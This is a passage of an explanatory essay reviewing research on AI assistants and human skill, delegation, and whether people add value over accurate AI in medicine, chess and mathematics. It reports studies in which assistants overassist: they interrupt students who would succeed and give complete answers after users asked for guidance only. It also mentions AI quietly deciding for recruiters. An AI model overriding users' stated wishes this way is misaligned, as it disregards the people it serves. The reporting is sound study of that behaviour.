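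Most people could never afford that kind of help. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy points out that AI agents make it worthwhile to compare insurance policies or negotiate a lease, which many people now don't bother to do. When an agent bargains for a tenant who would otherwise have signed whatever her landlord sent, she gains a choice, even if she couldn't explain how it bargained.

People can also do worse by overriding an assistant. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. In different games, an AI acted as an adviser that recommended moves, commented on the player's own plan, or acted as a delegate that made moves the player could not veto. Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the adviser again and 19% the delegate. But groups with the delegate captured about 62% of the possible gains, compared with 54% for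 groups without AI in an earlier experiment. Groups with the adviser did hardly better than those without AI, because players ignored or changed its suggestions.

This result supports delegation less than it seems to. The delegate's advantage was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help. Players had 60 seconds per turn and the AI took about ten of them, which left players less time to consider its advice. The experiment also counted only chips, but people tend to propose even swaps because they seem fair, and giving up a few points to be fair is a choice rather than a mistake.

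The comparison with lawyers also leaves out why it is reasonable to trust them. A lawyer owes her client loyalty and can lose her licence, and the client can sue her. Human agents have conflicts of interest too, such as the estate agent who wants a quick sale, but courts and legislators have had centuries to deal with those. For AI agents much of this is unsettled, including who should pay for the second snowboard. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* notes that courts in most countries would have to ask whether the person had authorised the specific deal, but the agents in the experiment had only a general mandate from a short interview.

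People who already use agents seem to care most about setting limits. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts by users of an agent called OpenClaw, and concluded that they care about what the agent may spend, what it may access and when it must ask them. Overseeing the agent took little effort before or after a task, but more when it stopped partway through to ask. A house seller can set similar limits by telling an estate agent to turn down any offer under $400,000 and to call before accepting one.

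## Can assistants be built and used so that people keep their abilities?

An assistant that suggests how to start a problem, instead of giving the solution, leaves most of the work to the person who asked. In the fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who asked for hints did better afterwards than people who asked for answers, but the participants had chosen which kind of help to ask for. Other researchers have tried to change what people ask for, or what the assistant gives them, and then tested what they can do alone.

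### Charging for help

Charging for help may lead people to ask only when they are really stuck. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* tested this in 2026 on 124 American graduates. In each puzzle, participants had to put six objects in the only order that satisfied five rules. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under randomly assigned conditions, then alone again for about eight. In the middle phase, one group had no AI. The others could press a button that revealed the correct position of one object, for either 0.1 or 0.18 points. Solving a puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents, so help cost about 1.5 or 2.7 cents.

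| Group | Requests per person | Improvement, first to last phase (correct objects per minute) | Seconds per puzzle, last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (42 people) | none | 1.95 | 92 |
| Expensive help (39) | 3.3 | 1.66 | 87 |
| Cheap help (43) | 6.7 | 1.32 | 112 |

All three groups were about equally accurate in the last phase, but the people who'd had cheap help were clearly slower. The evidence for the other differences is weak. The gap in requests, and the gap in improvement between cheap help and no AI, meet only a lenient statistical threshold that chance alone would meet one time in ten.

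How long people thought before asking for help predicted their improvement better than how often they asked. The researchers estimated that people who worked alone for one more of the 20 minutes ended up about 1.5% more accurate and 2.5% faster. The number of requests did not predict improvement after accounting for initial ability. The researchers didn't assign thinking times, so more patient people may simply learn more. But if the link is causal, an assistant should get people to think longer before they ask, and doesn't need to limit their questions.

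A penalty for asking AI for more help probably has to involve something people care about. Maier and colleagues had 704 people in Britain practise fractions in August 2026. In some groups, a correct answer earned 10 points if the person had used no AI or only general guidance from it, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. People couldn't exchange the points for anything, and the researchers found no evidence that the points changed what people asked for or how well they did later.

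### Showing people what they hand over

The same experiment tested feedback. After each problem, some participants saw a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding. A chart showed where their work fell between "All with you" and "Mostly the assistant". The message didn't tell them how much help to ask for, and the complete answer was always available.

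People who got feedback asked for the complete answer on about 12% of problems, compared with 16% for those who had the assistant without feedback. On a test without AI, the feedback group solved about 66% of the problems, and the other group solved 60%. Feedback has the most promising result of these remedies because the comparison was randomised and nobody lost access to anything.

That effect is a bit surprising for such a small change in behaviour, since a drop from 16% to 12% is less than half a problem out of nine. The feedback may also have made people read the solutions more carefully. The test came straight after the practice, so we don't know whether the gain lasts. Someone who saw a message like this after every request for a year would probably stop reading it.

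The experiment also found no clear harm from the assistant by default. People who had it without feedback or special points solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for people with no AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This assistant gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the answer, and only 39% of that group ever did. By contrast, most people in the fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues mainly asked for answers.

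### Hints and first attempts

Most assistants go beyond guidance. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had language models teach a simulated student who was doing mathematics, debugging code and solving brain teasers. The teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once. The models interrupted in 90% of cases, on average after seeing 18% of the reasoning. When the student would have got the answer right anyway, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still interrupted 98% of the time. About a quarter of the interruptions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5% did the opposite. The interruptions didn't reliably help the student with similar new problems.

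Fifty people did the same job on some of the brain teasers. They interrupted later and less often than the models, and tended to give hints where the models gave complete solutions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since typing each message takes a person effort. The student was also a small language model, so the study doesn't show what people would learn. But telling the models to step in only if truly necessary made little difference. Showing them the whole attempt and whether it was right did help, and they then interrupted fewer than 3% of the correct ones. So part of the problem is that the models step in before they can tell whether a student will succeed.

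Developers can train or instruct an assistant to withhold answers. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons, has an AI tutor called Khanmigo. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) reports that one set of changes to Khanmigo's instructions cut how often it gave away the final answer by about 86% and also made it faster. Hints protected the students in Hamsa Bastani's trial, but they don't suit everyone. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers demotivated weaker learners and made them rely on the system more. They also cite research in which users got around the restriction.

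In one test, people who practised by trying first did no better later than people who saw the AI's answer straight away. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) had 552 American adults practise judging health claims. One group saw the AI's answer first, while the other looked at the evidence and committed to a judgement before seeing it. About eight days later, 474 of them returned and judged 16 new claims without the AI's answers. The odds of being right were about 21% lower in the group that had tried first, a difference just short of statistical significance. Every participant had practised, so the study can't establish whether either group learned anything. Committing to "true" or "false" may also take too little effort to count as practice.

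### AI tutors

The most impressive results come from tutors that teachers built for a particular course. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues gave undergraduates two physics lessons in random order, one in a well-designed class and one with an AI tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that students learned roughly twice as much with the tutor, as measured by a test right afterwards. According to the Hechinger Report, the tutor used the same exercises and feedback notes as the class and encouraged students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. The researchers see such a tutor as a way to introduce difficult material, which would free class time for projects and harder problems (Harvard, 2024).

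That trial compared the tutor with a class, not with students doing the same exercises alone, so some of the gain may have come from students working at their own pace. The trial also didn't measure what students remembered months later.

Two British trials suggest that AI tutors can help students learn. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), from Google and the education company Eedi, 165 students at five secondary schools got help with mathematics by text chat. Those with an AI tutor did at least as well as those with a human tutor. However, an expert checked every message the AI drafted and changed about a quarter of them by more than a character or two. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found that students who used a science tutor called Medly did better than those who revised as usual, with an effect size (g) of 0.33. But 31% of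 the 929 students never took the final test, with more dropouts in the control group, which could have biased the result in either direction.

Homework marks are a poor guide to whether a tutor works. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), half of a class of 153 students learning to write mathematical proofs got access to AI help earlier than the rest. Before the others had access, these students scored 2.6 points higher on homework. On an exam without AI, they averaged 70.0 and the others averaged 71.5, which was not a significant difference.

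The largest trial had the most sobering results. Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. In each school, they randomly picked grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during the remedial mathematics sessions that struggling students already attended. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and the programme cost about $15 per student. Human tutoring typically adds about 0.3 standard deviations, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student.

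The gain was about what earlier research would predict from the same exercises without any AI. Records of students' messages suggest this was because they wrote to the tutor, Khanmigo, infrequently and rarely to reason about the maths. Although 96% of students tried it, the typical student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to its questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. One student demanded the answer, saying there was no point in redoing a question they had already got wrong. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open by default, but this had no detectable effect on how often students wrote to it.

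Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, told Chalkbeat that the trial highlighted "how much motivation matters". In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he prefers a larger figure of 0.14, the estimated effect of taking part for a full year. This estimate comes from the second year alone and assumes that students stop benefiting as soon as they leave the remedial programme, so it is too high if they keep some of the benefit.

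These trials are good evidence that AI doesn't inevitably make people learn less. But the successful tutors worked with students who were in a lesson or revising for an exam, and a tutor that waits for questions does little for a 12-year-old who doesn't want to ask any.

### Practising without AI

The Tennessee result is also decent evidence that ordinary practice helps. Students in the chosen grades did about 30 minutes of exercises a week, mostly without consulting the tutor, and improved.

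It is less clear how much practice an expert needs to keep a skill. The Polish endoscopists still worked without AI on some days, so if they did lose skill, those days didn't prevent it. One possible reason is that doctors who miss an adenoma usually never find out, whereas students on Khan Academy see at once that an answer is wrong. A hospital could give doctors feedback by having them examine a recording alone and then showing them what the AI would have marked, though this might work no better than the test with health claims did.

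### Scoring assistants on agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure whether assistants support their users' agency. It tests six behaviours, each with 500 messages that a language model wrote from imaginary users. Another model marks the assistants' replies, starting from 10 and deducting points for faults. In the test of learning, for example, an assistant loses 7 points for giving the complete solution and 4 for asking no guiding questions. The table shows the average scores of 25 models as percentages.

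| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a liking for palindromes, above something like money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39% |
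| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33% |

The score for learning is the most worrying, because these users had asked the assistant not to state the answer. The typical reply went through the solution step by step and then gave the answer. Some of the other scores depend on a contestable idea of agency. For example, an assistant loses points for choosing between two jobs when the user has asked it to choose, though it is arguably respecting her wishes. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users may prefer low-scoring assistants, and they advise developers not to treat the scores as targets. Human raters also agreed only weakly about which replies were good. Each test is a single message, so the tests would miss an assistant that gradually takes over someone's decisions.

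Newer models weren't consistently better. Many older ones almost never asked a clarifying question, while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and other recent models scored between 62% and 81% on doing so. But on social boundaries, Anthropic's models fell from around 90% for Claude 3.5 to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4. Developers have since replaced all of these models, but the weakness seems to remain. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (October 2026) pooled several benchmarks and found that models did worst at supporting people's judgement and agency, for instance by giving them what they need to decide for themselves rather than telling them what to do.

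A developer could train an assistant directly to help people keep their abilities. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) describes a system that drafts several replies and picks the one that scores highest on a formula that rewards helpfulness and support for autonomy and penalises dependency and coercion. The system scored 0.07 higher on that formula than a standard training method, a modest gain given that it uses the same formula to choose its replies.

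### Is it paternalistic?

An adult who asks for an answer usually wants the answer. An assistant that responds with a guiding question treats him like a schoolboy, and he may know he'll never need the skill it is trying to teach. One such question is a minor annoyance, but 20 a day would give him good reason to complain.

The complaint is much weaker against the kind of feedback Maier and colleagues tested, because the person can still get the answer. It is weaker still if they chose the added difficulty themselves, as people do when they pay a trainer to make them run. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) describes a prototype in which people solving puzzles set how long they had to be idle before help arrived and how many moves it would cover.

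Assistants could also ask people which skills they want to keep. The woman with the letters might want to stay good at arguing with her landlord and consoling her friends, but be happy never to think about an insurance form again. Her assistant would fill in the forms without comment, but when the landlord wrote, it would ask her to draft the reply herself. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already offer learning modes that guide users with questions, so this wouldn't be a large technical step.

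Her choice has limits. She might override it at eleven at night, when she is tired and the letter is due. She might also overlook some skills she'll miss, such as noticing that a contract lacks a clause. And a child of 12 can't be expected to know which skills will matter at 30. Most people think parents and teachers should be somewhat paternalistic about that.

Practising a skill is a waste of time if the skill won't matter, but people can be unsure whether it will. Suppose a tenant spends five hours a year writing her own letters to her landlord, and this is enough to keep her good at arguing. If lacking the skill when she needed it would be as bad for her as losing 100 hours, practising is worthwhile as long as the chance of needing it is above 5% a year. The chance of needing a skill may be far higher for a surgeon, and it is close to zero for someone who used to do long division by hand.

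### Who would pay for it?

Even people who would benefit from an assistant that helps them keep their abilities may choose one that simply answers. A student whose school provides a tutor that withholds answers can get them from another chatbot at home. User ratings won't correct this, since people tend to give high ratings to conversations in which the assistant risks taking over their judgement.

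A developer that earns money from each use has a further reason not to build these features. In the logic-puzzle experiment, help that cost 80% more attracted half as many requests, so the average person spent about 10% less on it. The numbers are noisy, and a real company would have saved some compute, but it wouldn't have earned anything from people solving puzzles faster afterwards. A customer who learns to write her own letters will ask for fewer of them. The benefit to her may come years later, and she won't know which assistant helped her learn. Liu and colleagues describe today's systems as "optimized only for short-term helpfulness".

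A customer on a flat subscription pays the same however much she uses the assistant, and she costs less to serve if she asks less. The developer can therefore afford to teach her, as long as she doesn't cancel. Schools have a stronger reason to pay for an assistant that teaches, because they test what their students can do without it. Most employers don't run such tests. They get the extra output from an assistant immediately, while a worker who keeps her skills can take them to a competitor.

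## Does a person add anything to an AI that is better at the task?

Suppose an AI system reads 100 X-rays and gets 90 right. A radiologist then reviews its answers and can overrule any of them. She corrects 4 of its 10 errors but changes 9 of its 90 right answers to wrong ones. Together they get 90 + 4 − 9 = 85 right, so the hospital would have done better to use the AI's answers unchanged.

The radiologist can tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, since she overrules 40% of the wrong ones and only 10% of the right ones. But the AI is right nine times as often as it is wrong, so she has far more chances to do harm than good.

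### When overruling the AI helps

Let p be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and s the share of its right answers that she spoils. Then

accuracy together = p + c(1 − p) − sp

This is higher than p only if c(1 − p) is greater than sp, which means that

c ÷ s > p ÷ (1 − p)

So the better the AI is, the more selective the person has to be.

| AI's accuracy | How many times likelier she must be to correct an error than to spoil a right answer |
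|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 98% | 49 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

The radiologist manages 4, which would be more than enough with an AI that is right 60% of the time. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, a person who catches half of the errors improves accuracy only if they spoil fewer than about one in 100 of its right answers.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive an equivalent condition and apply it to seven medical studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. In three studies, the final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians' first diagnoses and the AI's answers. The clinicians' first diagnoses in those three had been slightly more accurate than the AI's answers. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and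 their final decisions were still less accurate than its answers.

One of the four involved radiologists reading knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. By a rough calculation from the published counts, they corrected 66% of its errors and replaced 20% of its right answers with wrong ones. The first rate was 3.3 times the second, but it had to be 4.1 times as high to match the AI's accuracy alone, so accuracy fell to 77%. In nearly all the cases where the AI was right and the radiologist's final answer was wrong, the radiologist had started with a wrong answer and kept it. In a study of spinal X-rays, by contrast, orthopaedists corrected 86% of the AI's errors and replaced 11% of its right answers with wrong ones, and accuracy rose from 78% to 88%.

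A person who fails the test when she reviews everything may pass it if she reviews less. Suppose the AI in the opening example flags the 20 X-rays it is least sure of, and these include 8 of its 10 errors. If the radiologist checks only those and is as accurate as before, she corrects about 3 errors and changes about 1 right answer to a wrong one, for a score of 92. This works only if the AI can recognise which cases it is likely to get wrong, and if those cases aren't unusually hard for her too.

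The condition also treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they aren't. The radiologist who corrects 4 errors and introduces 9 is still worth having if the errors she corrects are, on average, more than 2.25 times as harmful as the ones she introduces. That could easily be true if she catches tumours the AI missed and her own mistakes lead only to unnecessary follow-up scans.

### What the experiments found

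The largest summary of the evidence is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers experiments with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents did most of the searching, reading and data extraction for it. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (effect size g = 0.53), which is good evidence of augmentation.

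In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out eight unusual experiments of the 54 shrinks the gap to −0.20. More than nine-tenths of all the comparisons didn't test the AI alone, so they can't show whether the person contributed anything.

The true loss may be slightly smaller than these figures suggest. Picking whichever partner scored higher in each experiment favours partners that scored well by chance. Researchers may also be more likely to test the AI alone when they expect it to do well. The agents could have misread some papers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 at each stage themselves. On the other hand, they included only peer-reviewed papers, which usually take months to appear, so most of the AI systems in them were weaker than today's.

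The same researchers' earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), covered 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. It also found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

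In one group of experiments from that analysis, the AI was right 73% of the time at two different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, people who now improve on the AI's results can end up making them worse as the AI improves, even if they are as skilled as ever.

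How people and AI share the work seems to matter too. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI divided the work. This is only a correlation, but it fits the example of the radiologist who checks 20 X-rays instead of 100.

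### Different mistakes

Someone who is worse than the AI overall can still help if she makes different mistakes. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor in 80. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only about 2 cases, so a hospital that always knew which of them to believe could get about 98 right. But if the doctor is also wrong in all 10 cases the AI gets wrong, choosing between their answers can't improve on the AI's 90.

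Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, tested this idea on 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition system. They combined each pair's answers with a formula that gave more weight to the more confident partner. Pairs whose errors overlapped little gained 4.2% in accuracy over their better member, while those whose errors overlapped more gained 0.3%, which could be chance. The paper's approximate formula for the dividing line between these two groups is less useful because it works only when both partners are close to guessing. If both are right 80% of the time, it puts the line at a correlation of 3.2, but a correlation can't be higher than 1.

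Medical diagnosis shows the same pattern, at least with the AI of a few years ago. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a 2025 study that combined answers from doctors and five AI models on more than 2,100 written cases. Groups of AI models beat 85% of the doctors, but mixed groups did best, because doctors often knew the answer when the AI failed. The groups were simulated, so no doctor could abandon a right answer or overrule a correct colleague. The results suggest that a person's independent opinion can be useful even when letting that person overrule the AI is not.

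A person's errors and an AI's often overlap more than one might hope. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) point out that some cases are hard for everybody, and that an AI trained on doctors' writing may pick up doctors' bad habits. They want hospitals to measure the overlap before adopting an AI. In their invented example, doctors are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.7% of cases. The hospital finds that both are wrong in 1.5%, so the AI is a weaker safeguard than its accuracy suggests. An update could make the AI more accurate but less useful as a check if the remaining errors are ones doctors also make.

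### Doctors with AI and AI alone

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 instructed to work as a colleague. It analysed each case, compared its diagnoses with the doctor's, and commented on the differences. Seventy American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% when they used only conventional resources such as medical databases.

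The AI alone averaged 87%, based on only 30 answers. The difference between that and the doctors' scores with AI could be chance, so the doctors may have added or subtracted a little. In an earlier trial with the same cases, doctors using ordinary GPT-4 scored 76%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The new design seems to have helped doctors make much better use of the AI's advice, but they still didn't outscore the AI alone.

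The trial also shows how easily one opinion can influence another. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, compared with 3% when the AI did. Doctors can be influenced too. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong advice from an AI lowered doctors' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though they'd had 20 hours of training in using AI.

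Written cases can make diagnosis look easier than it is, because someone has already picked out the relevant facts. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) instead used the records of 76 real patients from an emergency department in Boston. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced doctors each suggested diagnoses from the text available at three points in the patient's visit. Two other doctors graded the answers and could almost never tell which came from the AI. The table shows how often the AI and each doctor included the right diagnosis or something very close.

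| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First examination by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 got 51 patients right and the better doctor got 42. By the time patients were admitted, its lead over that doctor had shrunk to two patients, which is too few to mean much. The study didn't test how well a doctor and o1 could do together. To improve on o1's triage results, a doctor would have to be only about twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one. The doctors in the study had only the text, and a doctor who can also see the patient may well manage that.

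Diagnosis is also a fairly small part of emergency medicine. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency doctors often have to decide how urgent a case is and where to send the patient, whether or not they know exactly what is wrong. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, acknowledges in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* that o1 would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. None of the researchers thinks the results justify replacing doctors.

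In another part of the study, doctors and AI models decided how to treat patients in five written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 41%, about the same as GPT-4 alone at 42%. The preview version of o1, working alone, scored 89%. A hospital that had spent a year teaching its doctors to work well with GPT-4 could have gained more by switching to the newer model.

Even o1 is now an old model, released on 5 December 2024 according to the study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). A month later, the best score on *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025), a test of difficult questions from many disciplines, was 8%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using software tools, as Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Answering exam questions is different from treating patients, but it would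 be surprising if doctors had improved as quickly.

Some studies find that a person working with an AI outperforms the AI alone. In a 2026 trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with AI were more accurate than both the AI alone and students without it. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians using AI and found that the combination did not always beat the AI alone, which implies that it sometimes did.

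The best counterexample comes from outside medicine. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. People alone got 55.5% right and OpenAI's GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people working with GPT-4o scored higher than either. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers. People who were better at working out what information the AI had gained more from working with it, though they were no better at solving problems alone.

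Conversation seems to have made the difference. Riedl and Weidmann also looked at an experiment in which people got the AI's answer and an explanation but couldn't reply. Whenever the AI was wrong, those people did worse than people working without it. A person who can ask questions may notice a flaw in the AI's argument, or give it a hint that leads both to an answer neither had.

This result is a problem for the view that people only get in the way, but it may not hold for an AI that is right 98% of the time. An AI that is right 71% of the time leaves a lot to correct, and to improve on it, a person needs to be only about 2.4 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

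Medical Economics concludes the opposite, that bringing a doctor back in tends to make outcomes worse once AI alone is reliably better. That is a fair summary for a doctor who can overrule every answer, but it doesn't follow for one who examines the patient, asks the AI questions, or reviews only the doubtful cases.

### Human-computer chess teams

Chess players have already faced this question. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explained that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

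In 2005 a website held a chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Teams of people with computers beat even the strongest machines playing alone. The winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, were American amateurs who used three ordinary computers and were skilled at getting the programs to examine positions more deeply. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Many people took this as a model for working with AI in general.

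The advantage didn't last. In 2005, chess programs calculated very well but often misjudged long-term plans, so a person who knew their weaknesses could tell when to overrule them. Programmers gradually removed those weaknesses. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. Stockfish later became far stronger, and a person who overrules a top program today is almost always making a mistake.

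It is hard to say exactly when people stopped helping, because tournaments for mixed teams of people and computers became rare. The best remaining evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days to choose a move and may use computers. Nearly all top-level games now end in draws. Some of these players think they still add something by steering the program towards promising positions, but if they do, it rarely wins them a game.

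For at least eight years after a computer beat the best human chess player in 1997, people working with chess computers still improved the computers' play. People can therefore still be useful after AI overtakes them, but a partnership that works now may not keep working. AI is improving faster in many fields than chess programs did after 1997, so the period in which people still add something may be shorter.

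### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematics is the hardest case for the view that people will always add something, because a computer can often check the answer. Programs such as Lean go through a proof line by line and accept it only if every step follows, which leaves no errors for a person to correct.

AI found an unusually large number of mathematical proofs in 2026. In September, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October, OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of the Yang–Mills problem, which, like Navier–Stokes, is one of the seven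 Millennium Prize problems.

OpenAI and Anthropic also both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve, which many other results had assumed. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI appeared in November, as did AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP.

People still contributed by posing all these problems, most of them decades ago, and agreeing that they were important. Companies presumably set their AI to work on them partly for that reason.

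People also supplied earlier ideas, though how much they contributed is disputed. A committee of five outside experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof in November. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues, writing for the committee in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), said OpenAI hadn't properly credited the human work on which the proof rests. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

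On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof for the harder case with no outside force, as Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). They relied heavily on AI, so it is unclear how much of the credit is theirs, but the proof at least suggests that mathematicians working with AI can still be at the front of the field. However, Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its models found the core of the paper's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with no human input.

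Experts also have to judge what a proof means. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a set of definitions, but not that the definitions capture what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory. If they don't, even a flawless proof can fail to solve the intended problem. This is one reason to have a committee review a proof that a computer has already checked.

Finally, people try to understand the results. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) how researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A simpler proof lets more people see why the result is true and use the idea elsewhere.

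One leading conference now tests whether authors understand the papers they submit. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the organisers say AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission therefore needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, which are public and carry their names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The two previous conferences attracted about 800 submissions each, but by November the public list for 2027 had 1,665.

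Some theorists want universities to change how they hire as well. Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal for committees to consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test how well the candidate understands them. A video or an interview can show that a mathematician understands a proof but not that she was needed to produce it, a limitation that STOC's organisers seem to accept.

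### Which contributions may last?

Catching the AI's mistakes looks like the least secure role. The more accurate the AI becomes, the harder it is for a person's corrections to do more good than harm, and in mathematics a computer can already do the checking. People will keep this role longest where AI is still unreliable, or where they make different errors from the AI and the work is organized to use that difference.

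People can also add information that the AI doesn't have. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the cases came with the patient's history, examination and test results already written down. In a real clinic, somebody has to ask the questions, press on the abdomen and notice that the patient looks frightened. A doctor who does this can improve the diagnosis even if the AI is better at diagnosis. But her advantage could shrink if the AI has cameras and sensors and talks to patients directly.

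Earlier human ideas will matter less as AI has more of its own results to build on. The Yang–Mills proof drew on decades of work by people. A proof in 2030 may draw mainly on work that AI did in 2028, which perhaps no person will have followed in full.

Choosing problems involves predicting which questions will lead somewhere and deciding what is worth knowing. AI could become better than any mathematician at the prediction. But if mathematicians care more about prime numbers than about some equally difficult question, they aren't making an error that a better AI could correct. An AI might predict their preferences very accurately, but those preferences would still be the standard for judging its predictions. The same is true of the woman who uses an assistant for her letters. It may know better than she does how to persuade her landlord, but it is up to her whether to fight the rent increase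 or move closer to her sister.

People's role in deciding what they want is secure only if they exercise it. The recruiters who let AI write their scoring sheets had this role too, but some of them didn't notice when the AI made the decision for them.

A mathematician who wants to understand a proof can't have an AI understand it for her, so she will have a reason to study mathematics however good AI gets. But her wish to understand the proof doesn't mean that her help is needed to produce it.

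## Could people still earn a living if AI could do every job?

Comparative advantage can make a worker worth hiring even if AI does every task better than she does. Whether she earns enough to pay her rent depends on how much the AI's time costs.

### Why an employer might hire the slower worker

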